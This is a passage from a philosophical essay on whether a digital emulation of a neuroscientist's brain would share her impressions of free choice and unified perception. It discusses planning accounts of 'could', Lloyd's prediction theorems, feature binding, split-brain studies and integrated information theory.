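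He also describes when the exemption ends. A person who falls from an aeroplane without a parachute can debate whether to go up or down, but knows that the debate makes no difference. An alcoholic who has decided to drink every morning so far may conclude that he will do so again today and stop treating it as a decision. McDermott thinks people lose their freedom when they stop believing that their decisions depend on their deliberation, even if that belief was true until they gave it up.

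If the neuroscientist's brain plans in this way, so does her copy. Engineers could test the idea much more directly on the copy than on her. They could look for the state that represents the copy's next act and check whether that state stays unsettled until the comparison ends. They could then fix that state early and see whether the choice still seemed open to the copy.

### Search and the word "could"

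The neuroscientist thinks that she could have the salad and that it isn't yet settled whether she will choose it. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces this "could" to the way a planner searches.

A simple planning program starts with a description of the present state, a goal, and a list of actions and their effects. In forward chaining, one of the simplest methods, it lists the states that its available actions would produce, then adds the states it could reach from those, and continues until the list includes the goal. Similarly, a driver who knows the way from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, can work out before leaving home in San Jose that Berkeley is reachable.

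The planner has to mark its own basic actions as reachable before determining which one it will perform, because it determines that by comparing where they all lead. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky suggests that the human brain has an instinctive planner of this kind, and that the mark "reachable" feels like being able to do something. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take it to mean that only one action is possible. This contradicts the marks, which they mistake for features of the world.

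The AI researcher John McCarthy, in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), put a similar idea into symbols. Let Result(a, s) be the situation that an agent expects if it performs action a in situation s. For an agent with two available actions, a1 and a2, the choice is:

Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1 if the agent prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise.

Result covers both actions but doesn't specify which one will happen, so it amounts to a non-deterministic theory of the future. The rule for Choose then picks exactly one action. In McCarthy's example, greedy John can perform an action that leaves him with $2 million or one that leaves him with $1 million. He will certainly take the $2 million, but his brain makes that choice by working out what would happen if he took less.

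Such a process could run without giving anyone an impression of freedom. McCarthy thinks people feel free because they can introspect on the stage at which they have identified their options. Chess programs compare moves in the same way, but he says they are not conscious of doing so. A noughts-and-crosses program that looks up every move in a table makes no comparison, though it can play exactly the same moves as one that does. The neuroscientist's copy would compare its options and be able to introspect on the comparison.

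It is less clear whether the mark "reachable" misleads anyone. In the discussion below his post, Yudkowsky denies that he is calling choice an illusion. He holds that a man could jump off a cliff in the sense that he would jump if he chose to, even if his brain makes that choice physically impossible. This is close to the compatibilist view that an ability is a disposition. If he is right, the mark is accurate, and people go wrong when they infer from it that physics must leave each marked action possible. In Kammerer's terms, that mistake would be a sparse illusion for both the person and her copy.

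The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, that people's internal algorithms may never list many of the things they could do. It never occurs to the neuroscientist to pour the soup on the floor, but if someone asks, she will agree that she could have. Yudkowsky's account can answer this objection. If basic actions count as reachable by default, her brain can mark this one as reachable when the question comes up, even after lunch. *Solution to the free will homework problem*, by a discussion group that took up Yudkowsky's challenge, describes an algorithm that answers such questions by searching for possible histories. It answers yes to "Could I have eaten something different for breakfast today?", though the group is much less sure that people work the same way.

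Neither Yudkowsky nor McCarthy explains why a mark in a search should feel like anything. They don't need to if the aim is to explain the judgement that one's choices are open, since a state with the right effects on thought and speech would be enough. Their accounts explain why alternatives seem open better than they explain why choices seem independent of prior causes, because an item on a list of options can obviously have a cause.

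### Lloyd's theorems

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *A Turing test for free will* (2013), derives the impression of freedom from limits on prediction. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the laws of physics, and therefore any physical system that makes decisions. So he represents each decision-maker, or "decider", as a Turing machine with a number, d. Given problem number k, the decider answers yes (1) or no (0), or calculates forever.

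Suppose f is a perfect predictor. Given any d and k, it returns the answer decider d will give to problem k, or F, for "fail", if d will never answer. Suppose we then build a contrary decider that, given a number k, uses f to find out what decider k will do with problem k. It answers no if f returns yes, and yes if f returns no or F.

The contrary decider has its own number and can receive that number as its problem. It then uses f to predict its own choice and does something other than what f predicts. Any prediction from f about this case is therefore wrong, so no perfect predictor can exist. Alan Turing used the same kind of argument in the 1930s to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever finish.

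A diner has limited time to decide, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a deadline. Each has at most T steps, where T depends on the lengths of d and k, and failing to answer by the deadline counts as no. A perfect predictor exists for these deciders, because it can run any of them until the deadline and see the answer. The remaining question is whether a predictor could always be at least as fast as the decider.

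Suppose it could, so that f(d, k) always gives the right answer within the deadline. We can then arrange all the deciders and problems in an endless table, which might begin like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

Define a new decider g by the rule

g(k) = NOT f(k, k).

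To answer problem k, g looks up decider k's answer to that problem (in bold) and gives the opposite. In this table it answers no, yes, no. Its answer differs from decider 1's on problem 1, from decider 2's on problem 2, and so on, so g can't be any of the deciders in the table. But if f is fast enough to meet the deadline, g is too, because it only has to run f and reverse the answer. (Lloyd ignores the small extra time for the reversal.) The table includes every decider that meets the deadline, so g must be in some row n. Since f predicts every decider correctly, g(n) = f(n, n). But g is defined so that g(n) = NOT f(n, n), which is a contradiction. A predictor that works for every decider must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide.

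Lloyd applies the same kind of argument to deciders that can simulate others and answer questions about themselves. Such deciders must sometimes fail to answer, or take longer to predict a decision than to make it. He concludes that people think they have free will because, even in a deterministic world, they can't know what they will decide until they go through the process of deciding.

This conclusion is stronger than the theorems support. They rule out a general method for predicting all deciders, and the proofs rely on a decider that consults the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts. They leave open a quick and accurate way of predicting one particular brain, or most of its decisions. Lloyd himself gives an example. For years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos.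 He felt that anything was possible until he chose, while his wife knew what he would order. She could predict his choice from their earlier lunches without simulating his brain, and he could have made the same prediction.

Being unable to predict a process also doesn't make it feel free. Nobody knows when they will next sneeze, but sneezing doesn't feel like a choice. Participants in the button study by Deery and colleagues also distinguished ignorance from ability. However, *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* suggests that "could" just refers to the unknowability of an algorithm's choice. Yudkowsky had already distinguished the two using the example of a heart attack. "I could have a heart attack at any time" expresses uncertainty, while "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" would claim a strange ability.

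Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, agrees that we can't identify free will with unpredictability, and points out that one observer may easily predict what another can't. People who know what they will order still think they could order something else. So Lloyd has probably found something that often accompanies the impression of freedom, rather than its source.

Lloyd's "Turing test" consists of four questions that a system asks itself:

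1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Lloyd expects a system that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself. A computer's operating system passes, in his view, though he says that this doesn't make it conscious. The neuroscientist's copy would give the same answers as she would. But Lloyd acknowledges that a program with the four answers built in could give them too, and he intends the test for the system's own use, not as proof to others. The copy's answers also wouldn't show that its inability to predict its decisions makes its choices seem open.

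### A simulation that finishes first

Lloyd also imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than the brain runs and announces a decision before the person has made it. His theorems allow this because they concern the number of computational steps, and a faster machine can perform the same steps in less time. He thinks the announcement would be demoralising, even if it didn't take away people's sense of free will.

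This would be fairly simple to arrange for an emulation. Engineers could run a second instance of the neuroscientist's copy at ten times the speed, with the same inputs and pseudo-random numbers, and write down what it ordered. They would have to know the inputs in advance, including everything the waiter would say.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, argue that the speed of a simulation makes no difference to whether the person it simulates is free. They imagine a cook whose breakfasts depend on his memories. On some mornings he thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan him and his apartment, start a simulation, and lock the computer in a safe. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, the scientists can show him that it predicted the omelette before he thought of his wife.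 If it finishes afterwards, they can still tell him that it used only data from the night before, so his thoughts that morning had no influence on its result. He should therefore count as having free will in both cases or in neither.

They think he should ask whether the simulation also had to go through something like his memory of his wife. If it predicted the omelette by an unrelated method, he might have reason to worry that his thoughts didn't matter. If it contained counterparts of those thoughts, he can identify himself with the pattern of thinking, which produced the decision both in the safe and in the kitchen. Krumm and Müller conjecture that, for most processes, a computer that can reproduce every program's outputs must do so by simulating the process almost step by step. They haven't proved this or found a fully satisfactory way to state it. The conjecture isn't needed in the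 copy's case, because its faster twin runs the same program and so compares soup with salad in the same way.

So far nobody has told the decider anything before the decision. An announcement is a new input, and it may change the order. The engineers would therefore need to predict what the copy will do after hearing the prediction. Let h(p) be what it orders after hearing that it will order p. The announcement comes true only if h(p) = p, and whether there is such a p depends on the diner:

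| Kind of diner | Order after hearing "soup" | Order after hearing "salad" | True announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores predictions | Soup | Soup | "Soup" |
| Defies predictions | Salad | Soup | None |
| Follows predictions | Soup | Salad | Either |

The defiant diner behaves like Lloyd's g, and the engineers could not announce a correct prediction to her however much computing power they had. They could still write down a correct prediction and keep it from her.

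Suppose predictions don't affect what the copy orders. The engineers tell it that it will order soup, and it believes them. The accounts differ on whether the choice would still seem open. It should on Yudkowsky's account, because the salad stays marked as reachable however unlikely the copy is to order it, and on McDermott's, as long as the copy still compares the two meals before it orders. On Minsky's account, the copy might regard ordering soup as a habit and resent the engineers, but it would still have a will for the choices that nobody had predicted. Lloyd's explanation implies that the impression of freedom comes only from not knowing the outcome, so the impression should disappear.

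Engineers could test these different expectations by correctly telling some copies what they will choose, telling others nothing, and then asking them all how open the choice seemed. Nobody can do this yet, but the choice would very likely still seem open after a single correct announcement. People often hear a friend correctly predict their order, and they usually still feel that they could choose another dish.

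A long series of correct announcements might have more effect. The copy might come to think, like McDermott's alcoholic, that deliberating was pointless. It would be mistaken, because the announcements are correct only if they take its deliberation into account. If it then stopped comparing the options, it might well order something else.

### Noise from a formula

The pseudo-random numbers that stand in for the brain's noise come from a formula. A very simple generator multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16:

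x(n+1) = (5·x(n) + 3) mod 16.

A simple pseudorandom number generator multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and takes the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 1, it gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7 and 6 before returning to 1. The numbers look haphazard, but anyone who knows the formula and the last number can work out the next. Practical generators follow the same principle with far longer cycles.

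None of these explanations of the impression of freedom depends on whether the noise is truly random. Lloyd's argument is the same whether the decider is deterministic, has a source of random guesses, or is a quantum computer. McCarthy notes that making Result probabilistic, or even quantum, would not change the kind of free will he describes. In Minsky's account, the will exists partly because people refuse to see their choices as chance, and Yudkowsky says that someone who decided at random could hardly be in control of the decision.

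There is also a more general reason to expect no difference. The processes that produce the copy's judgement receive each random number but no information about how it was generated. If 11 comes up at a given moment, it has the same effect on the simulated neurons whether it came from a formula or from a decaying atom. Likewise, in a human brain, an undetermined event in a neuron affects its neighbours exactly as a determined event of the same size and timing would. So even if some of the neuroscientist's choices are undetermined, her sense that they are can't come from detecting the indeterminacy.

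The quality of the pseudorandom numbers could still matter. If the generator repeated after only 16 numbers, the copy might notice a pattern in its hesitations and start to see its choices as mechanical. A good generator would avoid this. Engineers could also tell the copy where its noise came from, which might change its theories about itself, but the options on a menu would probably still seem open to it.

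The source of the noise might matter more to whether the copy is free than to whether it feels free. Aaronson agrees that merely probabilistic events, such as radioactive decay, have nothing to do with freedom. But he tends to think free will requires a deeper unpredictability, for which no outside observer could reliably calculate even the probabilities, and he considers it an open scientific question whether brains have it. If they do and a copy doesn't, on his view the copy would lack something that free will requires. That lack alone would still give the copy no reason to feel less free.

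## The apparent unity of perception and how far it is mistaken

While the neuroscientist waits for her soup, she sees a red bowl on the next table, hears cutlery and feels slightly hungry. All of this seems to come to her together, as one scene. Her brain handles colour, movement, sound and hunger in largely separate places and at different speeds, so the impression may be mistaken, depending on what sort of unity she thinks she has found.

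She might mean that the red and the roundness belong to the same bowl. That takes feature binding, the assignment of separately processed features to one object. But the red of the bowl and the noise of the cutlery don't belong to one object, so binding can't explain why the whole scene seems unified. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, therefore distinguish the unity of a single object from two broader kinds. Experiences have access unity if their contents are jointly available, so that she can report, reason from and act on them together. They have phenomenal unity if she feels them together as parts of one experience, so that there is something it is like to see the bowl and hear the cutlery together, in addition to what it is like to do each.

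Binding and joint availability concern what a system does with its information, so a faithful copy has them to the same degree as the original. Phenomenal unity is harder to settle for both the original and the copy. Bayne and Chalmers defend the thesis that all of a subject's conscious states at any one time must be phenomenally unified, though they aren't certain of it. They report that Daniel Dennett thinks much of the apparent unity of consciousness is an illusion.

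### The binding problem

Suppose the next table holds a round red bowl and a square blue napkin. Some of the neuroscientist's neurons respond mainly to red, others to blue, to round shapes or to square ones. The bowl and napkin activate all four groups, but so would a blue bowl and a red napkin. She can tell these arrangements apart at a glance, so something in her brain must register which colour goes with which shape.

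A separate detector for every combination of features would solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Detecting 20 colours, 20 shapes, 20 directions of movement and 100 positions separately takes 160 kinds of detector. Detecting every combination takes 20 × 20 × 20 × 100 = 800,000. Some neurons do respond to combinations, but it's hard to believe that a brain has one for every object it might encounter.

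*Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres* summarises the psychologist Anne Treisman's theory that the brain first extracts features and then uses attention to integrate them. Attention selects one location at a time, and the brain joins the features it finds there into an object. Features outside the selected location may become separated from one another.

Another proposal is that neurons responding to the same object fire in step. The cells for red would then fire in step with those for round, and the cells for blue with those for square. In 1989 Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues found that cells in a cat's visual cortex responding to different parts of the visual field fired in step when one long bar crossed both parts, but not when two bars crossed them in opposite directions. Critics such as Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon replied that synchrony could at most label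 the features that belong together, and that some other process would have to determine which ones do.

A third account relies on recurrent processing, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. The early areas register fine detail at exact positions, and the later areas recognise whole shapes. The exchange between them could link a recognised shape to the colour at its position. Victor Lamme, who developed this account, thinks the same exchange makes perception conscious.

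These mechanisms could work together, since attention might strengthen the returning signals and those signals might synchronize neurons. Researchers have not settled how much each contributes. The mechanisms would explain only how the brain uses red and round together. Bayne and Chalmers treat why a person *experiences* them together as a further question, and someone could fully answer the first question and still be puzzled by the second.

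### Letters in the wrong colours

In 1982 Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people three coloured letters in a row, with a black digit at each end. *Demystifying visual awareness* says people had to identify the digits first and then report the letters' identities, colours and positions. They often gave one letter the colour of another. Someone shown a blue A and a red B might report a red A. These errors, called illusory conjunctions, were more common than reports of a colour or letter that had not appeared. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, they can occur on up to 30% of trials in some conditions.

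Some of these reports may be guesses. *Demystifying visual awareness* attributes them to the difficulty of doing two tasks at once, and notes that the experimenters adjusted the display time until people made a moderate number of errors. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory Conjunctions*, question whether inattention is the cause. But a 2019 experiment described in *The eye that binds* found more of these errors for the left of two letters than for the right, although people were more accurate and more confident about the left one. Guessing should have produced the opposite pattern, so at least some of the errors are probably real misperceptions.

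A person who sees a red A where there was none is wrong about the letter but right that she seems to see a red A, so her illusion is visual and not yet introspective. It matters for introspection because a wrongly assembled object looks just as whole as a correctly assembled one. The neuroscientist can't tell from how the bowl looks whether her brain has bound its features correctly, and neither can her copy.

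### Colour before motion

Features of a single object may also reach perception at different times. In *A direct demonstration of perceptual asynchrony in vision* (1997), Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki showed people a pattern of squares whose colour and direction of motion both kept changing, and asked which colour went with which direction. People made consistent pairing errors, as if they saw each colour before the motion that accompanied it. Zeki's later review, *Area V5*, puts the lead at about 80 milliseconds and cites several experiments that also found that colour leads.

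Suppose the pattern alternates between red and green every 300 milliseconds, and between upward and downward motion at the same rate. Each time it turns red, it moves up for the first 100 milliseconds and down for the next 200. If motion takes 80 milliseconds longer than colour to reach perception, a viewer will see 180 milliseconds of red moving up and only 120 of red moving down. She'll say that the red pattern moves up, though it moved down for two-thirds of the time it was red.

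Moutoussis and Zeki concluded that people perceive colour and motion separately and at different times, and that the brain binds the features it perceives together. A delay between separate visual areas does not fully explain this difference in timing. The review *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* reports that people perceive colour 63 milliseconds before orientation, but that response times in different visual areas of macaque monkeys differ by no more than 20 milliseconds. In *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, Lo and Zeki (2014) also found a timing mismatch between two kinds of motion that the same areas process. By 2023, according to Physician's Weekly, conflicting results and weak methods had led some researchers to doubt that the effect existed.

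Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne had already given a reason in 1992 to be careful with such conclusions. They distinguished when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. These times can differ, just as a historian may write about 1945 before she writes about 1939. If someone taps the neuroscientist's forehead and toe at the same time, the signal from the toe has further to travel, but the taps may still feel simultaneous.

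One of their examples was an experiment by Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau. A red spot flashes on a screen, and then a green spot flashes a short distance away. People see a single spot that moves across and turns green about halfway. The brain can't have produced the green half of the journey before the green spot appeared, unless it guessed. It apparently represents the colour as changing before the green flash, even though that flash is what led it to represent a change.

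So even if the neuroscientist's brain finishes with colour 80 milliseconds before motion, it may represent the two as simultaneous. Her scene would then be unified in what it depicts, though her brain put it together in stages. Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston offered an explanation like this for the colour-motion effect in 2002. They found that the effect largely disappeared when the changes came more slowly, which a fixed delay can't easily explain. In their view, people match colours to directions by pairing conspicuous changes, and pair the wrong ones when the changes come fast.

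Dennett and Kinsbourne went further and denied that there is always a fact about exactly when a content becomes conscious. Even without that claim, their distinction shows that staggered processing doesn't make a unified appearance false. The neuroscientist would be under an introspective illusion only if she took the appearance to show that her brain registers everything at one moment, and few people have a view about that until someone asks.

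### The waiter who changes

People are also overconfident about how much of a scene they hold in mind. In 1998 Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin reported an experiment in which a stranger asked 15 pedestrians on a university campus for directions. During each conversation, two people carried a door between the stranger and the pedestrian, and a second stranger took the first one's place behind it. Only seven pedestrians noticed the switch. Psychologists call such failures change blindness. The neuroscientist might well not notice if a different waiter brought her soup, and most people are surprised to learn that they miss such changes.

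Missing a change doesn't prove that she never experienced the first waiter's face in detail. She may have experienced it and then lost it, or kept it and failed to compare it with the second. In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, a chapter of his 2010 book on the unity of consciousness, Bayne accepts that change blindness suggests introspection can mislead people about which conscious states they are in, though he calls this controversial.

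An older experiment, by George Sperling in 1960, shows more directly that joint availability has limits, since each row of a display can be available for report when all the rows together are not. He flashed 12 letters in three rows of four, and people could name only four or five of them. But if a tone just after the flash indicated which row to name, they could usually give about three of its four letters, whichever row it was.

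It is unclear whether those people *experienced* all 12 letters at once. They may have seen the whole display clearly, with most of it fading before they could name it, or they may have seen a few letters clearly and the rest as vague shapes. In either case, someone who thinks she could describe everything in front of her is mistaken about access unity, though she may still be right that whatever she experiences, she experiences together.

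### Patients with divided brains

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it as a last resort against severe epilepsy. Afterwards, a word shown on one side of the patient's view reaches only the opposite hemisphere, and in most people only the left hemisphere can speak. In a case from *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, a patient sees KEY on one side and RING on the other. He responds to each word separately, but never as if he had seen the word "key-ring".

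*A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* (Marinsek and Gazzaniga, 2016) collects evidence that each hemisphere of a split brain can assess its own states. Much of it comes from a patient known as P.S., whom Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues tested in the 1970s. They showed 12 words to one hemisphere or the other, and P.S. pointed to a rating from 1 (good) to 7 (bad). He gave "nice", "mother", "sex" and his own name, Paul, a 1 when his left hemisphere saw them and a 6 or 7 when his right hemisphere did. The ratings for half the words differed by at least four points, and those from the right hemisphere were almost always more negative.

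The second test makes the first hard to interpret. P.S. now said how much he *liked* each of 16 words, and the two hemispheres gave identical answers for 12 of them. Answering with his right hemisphere, he now said he liked "Paul" and "mom" very much, and liked "sex". His right hemisphere may have misunderstood the first scale, but it can't simply have reversed it, because there it agreed with the left that "car" and "money" deserved a 1 and "vomit" a 5. In a third test, he used Scrabble tiles to answer questions put to his right hemisphere. He correctly spelled his name and his girlfriend's, and gave his mood as GOOD and later SILLY. Asked what job he wanted, he spelled AUTOMOBILE RACE, though aloud he regularly said he wanted to be a draughtsman.

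Marinsek and Gazzaniga allow that some of these responses might be learned associations rather than introspection. They find that hard to believe of the Scrabble answers, because the tiles allow so many arrangements. If they're right, P.S. had two sets of introspective judgements, which sometimes disagreed.

Split-brain patients say that they feel no different after the operation. One patient, L.B., gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to pictures shown only to his right hemisphere. After three thumbs-down in a row, the experimenter questioned the last one, and L.B. said, "Guess I'm antisocial." His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no information about the pictures. He treated the response as a fact about his own character instead of saying that it wasn't his.

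Gazzaniga attributes such remarks to an "interpreter", a process in the left hemisphere that produces causal explanations for whatever the person does. In one test, experimenters sent a patient's right hemisphere an instruction to stand up. He stood, and when they asked why, he said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. Another patient drew a smiling face after his right hemisphere received the word "smile" and his left received "face". He explained the smile by asking who would want a sad face around. These explanations resemble those of the volunteers who justified choosing a photograph they had rejected.

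Marinsek and Gazzaniga distinguish an illusion of control from an illusion of unity. An early patient described trying to open a door with her right hand while her left tried to push it shut, and putting on a dress with one hand as the other pulled it off. She knew she had lost control of her left hand, but she blamed the muscles on that side and gave no hint that a second mind might be at work. Across many cases, Marinsek and Gazzaniga find that patients admit they can't control a hand but never report that their experience has split. The sense of control can therefore fail while the sense of unity persists, so the two must depend at least partly on different processes. They suggest that the interpreter helps to produce both in everyone.

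### One conscious agent or two

More recent experiments cast doubt on the assumption that these patients have two minds. In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely severed. The patients could not compare objects on opposite sides of their view, as the traditional account predicts. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in their view, and where it was, equally well aloud, with the left hand or with the right. Pinto and two colleagues argued in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) that such patients are single conscious agents with split perception. Both patients had their surgery decades before the tests, as *Discover* noted, so their brains may have found new ways to share information.

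Critics, including Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz, think the hemispheres might cue each other. One hemisphere could signal where an object was by slightly moving the eyes or face. A patient called Joe once did something like this openly. Experimenters showed a digit to his right hemisphere, and he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the right answer. This looks like two agents in conversation, though he may have known the digit all along and needed help to find the word.

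Pinto and Volz then joined ten other researchers to write *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review that concluded that the evidence could not show whether these patients have one consciousness or two. Besides cueing, the review considered two ways a divided brain might act as one. Information could cross through deeper structures that surgeons leave intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. It also proposed a new test. Experimenters could ask a patient to choose freely among four options and show the choice only by imagining something, such as a particular activity. They would then use a scanner to read what each hemisphere was imagining. If the hemispheres were two independent agents, they should often choose differently.

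Results from a newer group of patients have revived the traditional picture. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or on the other one. Surgeons had cut the whole callosum in three of the patients. In the fourth, BT, they had left about a centimetre at the back.

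| Patient | Callosum remaining | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | None | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | None | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

When TJ held an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, though she had located every touch on that hand when she could answer with the same hand. In another test, she failed to arrange coloured blocks into patterns with her right hand and said that something was wrong with her vision. She then quickly completed most of the patterns with her left hand.

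Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified responding that Pinto's team had reported, and they suspect cueing in the earlier patients. But their numbers are small. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which they count as no better than chance. At the 20% success rate they assume for guessing, he would get three or more right only about 6% of the time. De Haan and colleagues also cite patients who were about 80% correct when comparing real objects in their two hands. Patients may differ depending on their surgery and how long they have had to adapt.

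BT's surgery was much closer to a complete cut than to none, and the researchers expected him to pass only the visual tests, but he passed every test. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a brain-scanning study of the same group, found that activity in his two hemispheres was as well coordinated as in an intact brain. Michael Miller, who worked on both studies, thinks this could be direct evidence that a small connection at the back of the brain is enough for a unified conscious experience (Fernandez 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). It is good evidence about access unity, but treating it as evidence about phenomenal unity requires assuming that the two go together.

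### What it means to notice no disunity

Marinsek and Gazzaniga's reasoning suggests a general argument. Split-brain patients have divided minds but don't notice the division, so their sense of unity must arise whether or not their minds are unified. Other people's sense of unity presumably arises in the same way, so everyone's sense of unity is an illusion.

The last step doesn't follow. Let U be the claim that a person's experience is unified, and N the fact that she notices no disunity. By Bayes' rule,

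P(U | N) / P(not-U | N) = [P(N | U) / P(N | not-U)] × [P(U) / P(not-U)].

If people with divided experience would notice nothing, P(N | U) and P(N | not-U) are both close to 1, and so is the fraction in the first brackets on the right. Noticing nothing then barely changes the odds of unity. Similarly, a smoke alarm with a dead battery stays silent whether or not there is a fire, so its silence isn't evidence either way. The evidence from the patients weakens a popular reason for believing in unity, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary experience is divided.

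It isn't clear that the patients are wrong about themselves. Suppose L.B. had two streams of experience. The processes in his left hemisphere that produced the words "Guess I'm antisocial" had access to only one of them. If that stream was unified, a judgement that "this experience is unified" would have been true. The mistake was to assume that the thumb belonged to the same stream. Some part of him would have needed access to both streams to notice the division, and the surgery had removed that access. His remark was also about who had responded, and he could be wrong about that without having any view about whether his experiences were felt together.

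Failing to represent disunity is different from representing unity. People don't see a hole in their vision where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but probably few have ever judged that there is no hole. Similarly, the neuroscientist's brain may contain no information about any divisions in her experience, and she may infer from this that there are none. If that inference is false, it would be a sparse illusion in Kammerer's terms. Some philosophers, including Christopher Hill, doubt that unity has any feel of its own.

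De Haan and colleagues note that when people with intact brains follow several moving objects at once, each hemisphere tracks those on the opposite side, largely independently of the other. People still seem to see all the objects in one scene. If they do, phenomenal unity doesn't require the brain to integrate everything it processes. If they don't, people, including neuroscientists, are wrong about their own experience whenever they watch a busy street. The tracking results are compatible with both possibilities.

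### Defences of real unity

Bayne thinks that experience is unified even in split-brain patients. He argues that a counterexample has to show that one creature has two conscious states at the same time and that it doesn't have them together. Evidence for either claim tends to weaken the case for the other. If P.S. spells AUTOMOBILE RACE through his right hemisphere and says "draughtsman" through his left, that may be good evidence of two conscious wishes, but only if he is conscious of both at the same moment.

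Bayne's alternative, outlined in Closer To Truth, is a switch model in which a patient's consciousness moves between the hemispheres as attention shifts, so the patient has one stream whose source changes. This fits experiments in which Jerre Levy and colleagues showed patients faces made from halves of two different people. Patients mostly responded to the right half when naming the face, but to the left half when picking out a matching picture, whichever hand they used. The model has more difficulty with tasks in which both hemispheres work at the same time. Bayne would have to say that one of them is then working without consciousness, and someone who believes in two streams will ask why the same behaviour counts as conscious at one moment and not the next.

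Michael Tye, in his 2003 book *Consciousness and Persons*, rejects the question of what ties experiences together. He holds that the neuroscientist has one experience that represents the bowl, the cutlery and her hunger, rather than three experiences that something must unite. On this view, philosophers who speak of her visual or auditory experience are just describing part of that one experience's content. Tye is more willing than Bayne to accept exceptions to unity. He thinks a split-brain patient is one person whose consciousness is unified in daily life but divides briefly under special experimental conditions.

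Bayne and Chalmers also appeal to what people can imagine. It's easy to imagine seeing the bowl without hearing the cutlery, but very hard to imagine having both experiences at once with nothing it is like to have them together. This somewhat supports their thesis, but imagination may be a poor guide here, because anyone who imagines a divided mind from the inside has to imagine both halves, and so has already put them together in her own mind.

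Whether the copy's experience would be unified also depends on what unity is. If Tye is right that it depends on what an experience represents, a copy that represents the same things as the neuroscientist and feels anything at all would feel a single scene. Bayne believes unity instead requires a conscious state that includes all the others as parts, in which case the copy could represent the same scene without having a unified experience.

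## Whether perception could be unified in a digital computer

The neuroscientist judges that the red bowl, the clatter of cutlery and her hunger come to her together, so her copy will judge the same about itself. Whether both of them are right depends on whether her experience really has phenomenal unity and on whether a digital computer could have it too. That gives four cases:

| | A computer can have phenomenal unity | A computer cannot |
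|---|---|---|
| Her unity is real | Both are right | She is right and the copy is wrong |
| Her unity is only apparent | She is wrong, and the copy probably is too | Both are wrong |

If a person is wrong to believe that her perception is unified, a copy of her brain would probably be wrong about its own perception too, because it would inherit any division that came from how her brain is organised. The copy could be right only if unity depended on hardware and the engineers happened to choose hardware that provided it.

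If a person's perception is really unified and a computer's cannot be, an emulation of her brain has an introspective illusion that she lacks. This could happen without any mistake in the copying, just as the sentence "this page is handwritten" can be true on a letter and false on a photocopy of it.

Only phenomenal unity raises this possibility, because the copy has feature binding and access unity to the same degree as she does.

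### What Φ measures

Integrated information theory gives the most precise reason for thinking that a computer cannot have a unified experience. In *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, McQueen (2019) explains the theory's measure, Φ, with a small example based on an early version.

Two neurons, A and B, can each be on or off, and at every step each takes on the other's state. Suppose A is on and B is off. Without this information, the pair's next state could be any of four, but the present state and the wiring leave only one, with A off and B on. The pair therefore has two bits of information about its own future:

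I(AB) = log₂4 − log₂1 = 2.

Now ignore the connections. A's present state tells us nothing about A's next state, which depends on B, and the same goes for B. The integrated information is what the pair has beyond the sum of its parts:

Φ(AB) = I(AB) − [I(A) + I(B)] = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2.

A second pair, C and D, has the same wiring but no connection to A and B. Together the four neurons have four bits of information about their future, but each pair has two of those bits on its own, so Φ(ABCD) = 4 − (2 + 2) = 0. McQueen uses this as an idealised split brain, in which each hemisphere is a whole but the two together are not. In the full theory, Φ also includes information about the past and is calculated for the division of the system that makes the least difference.

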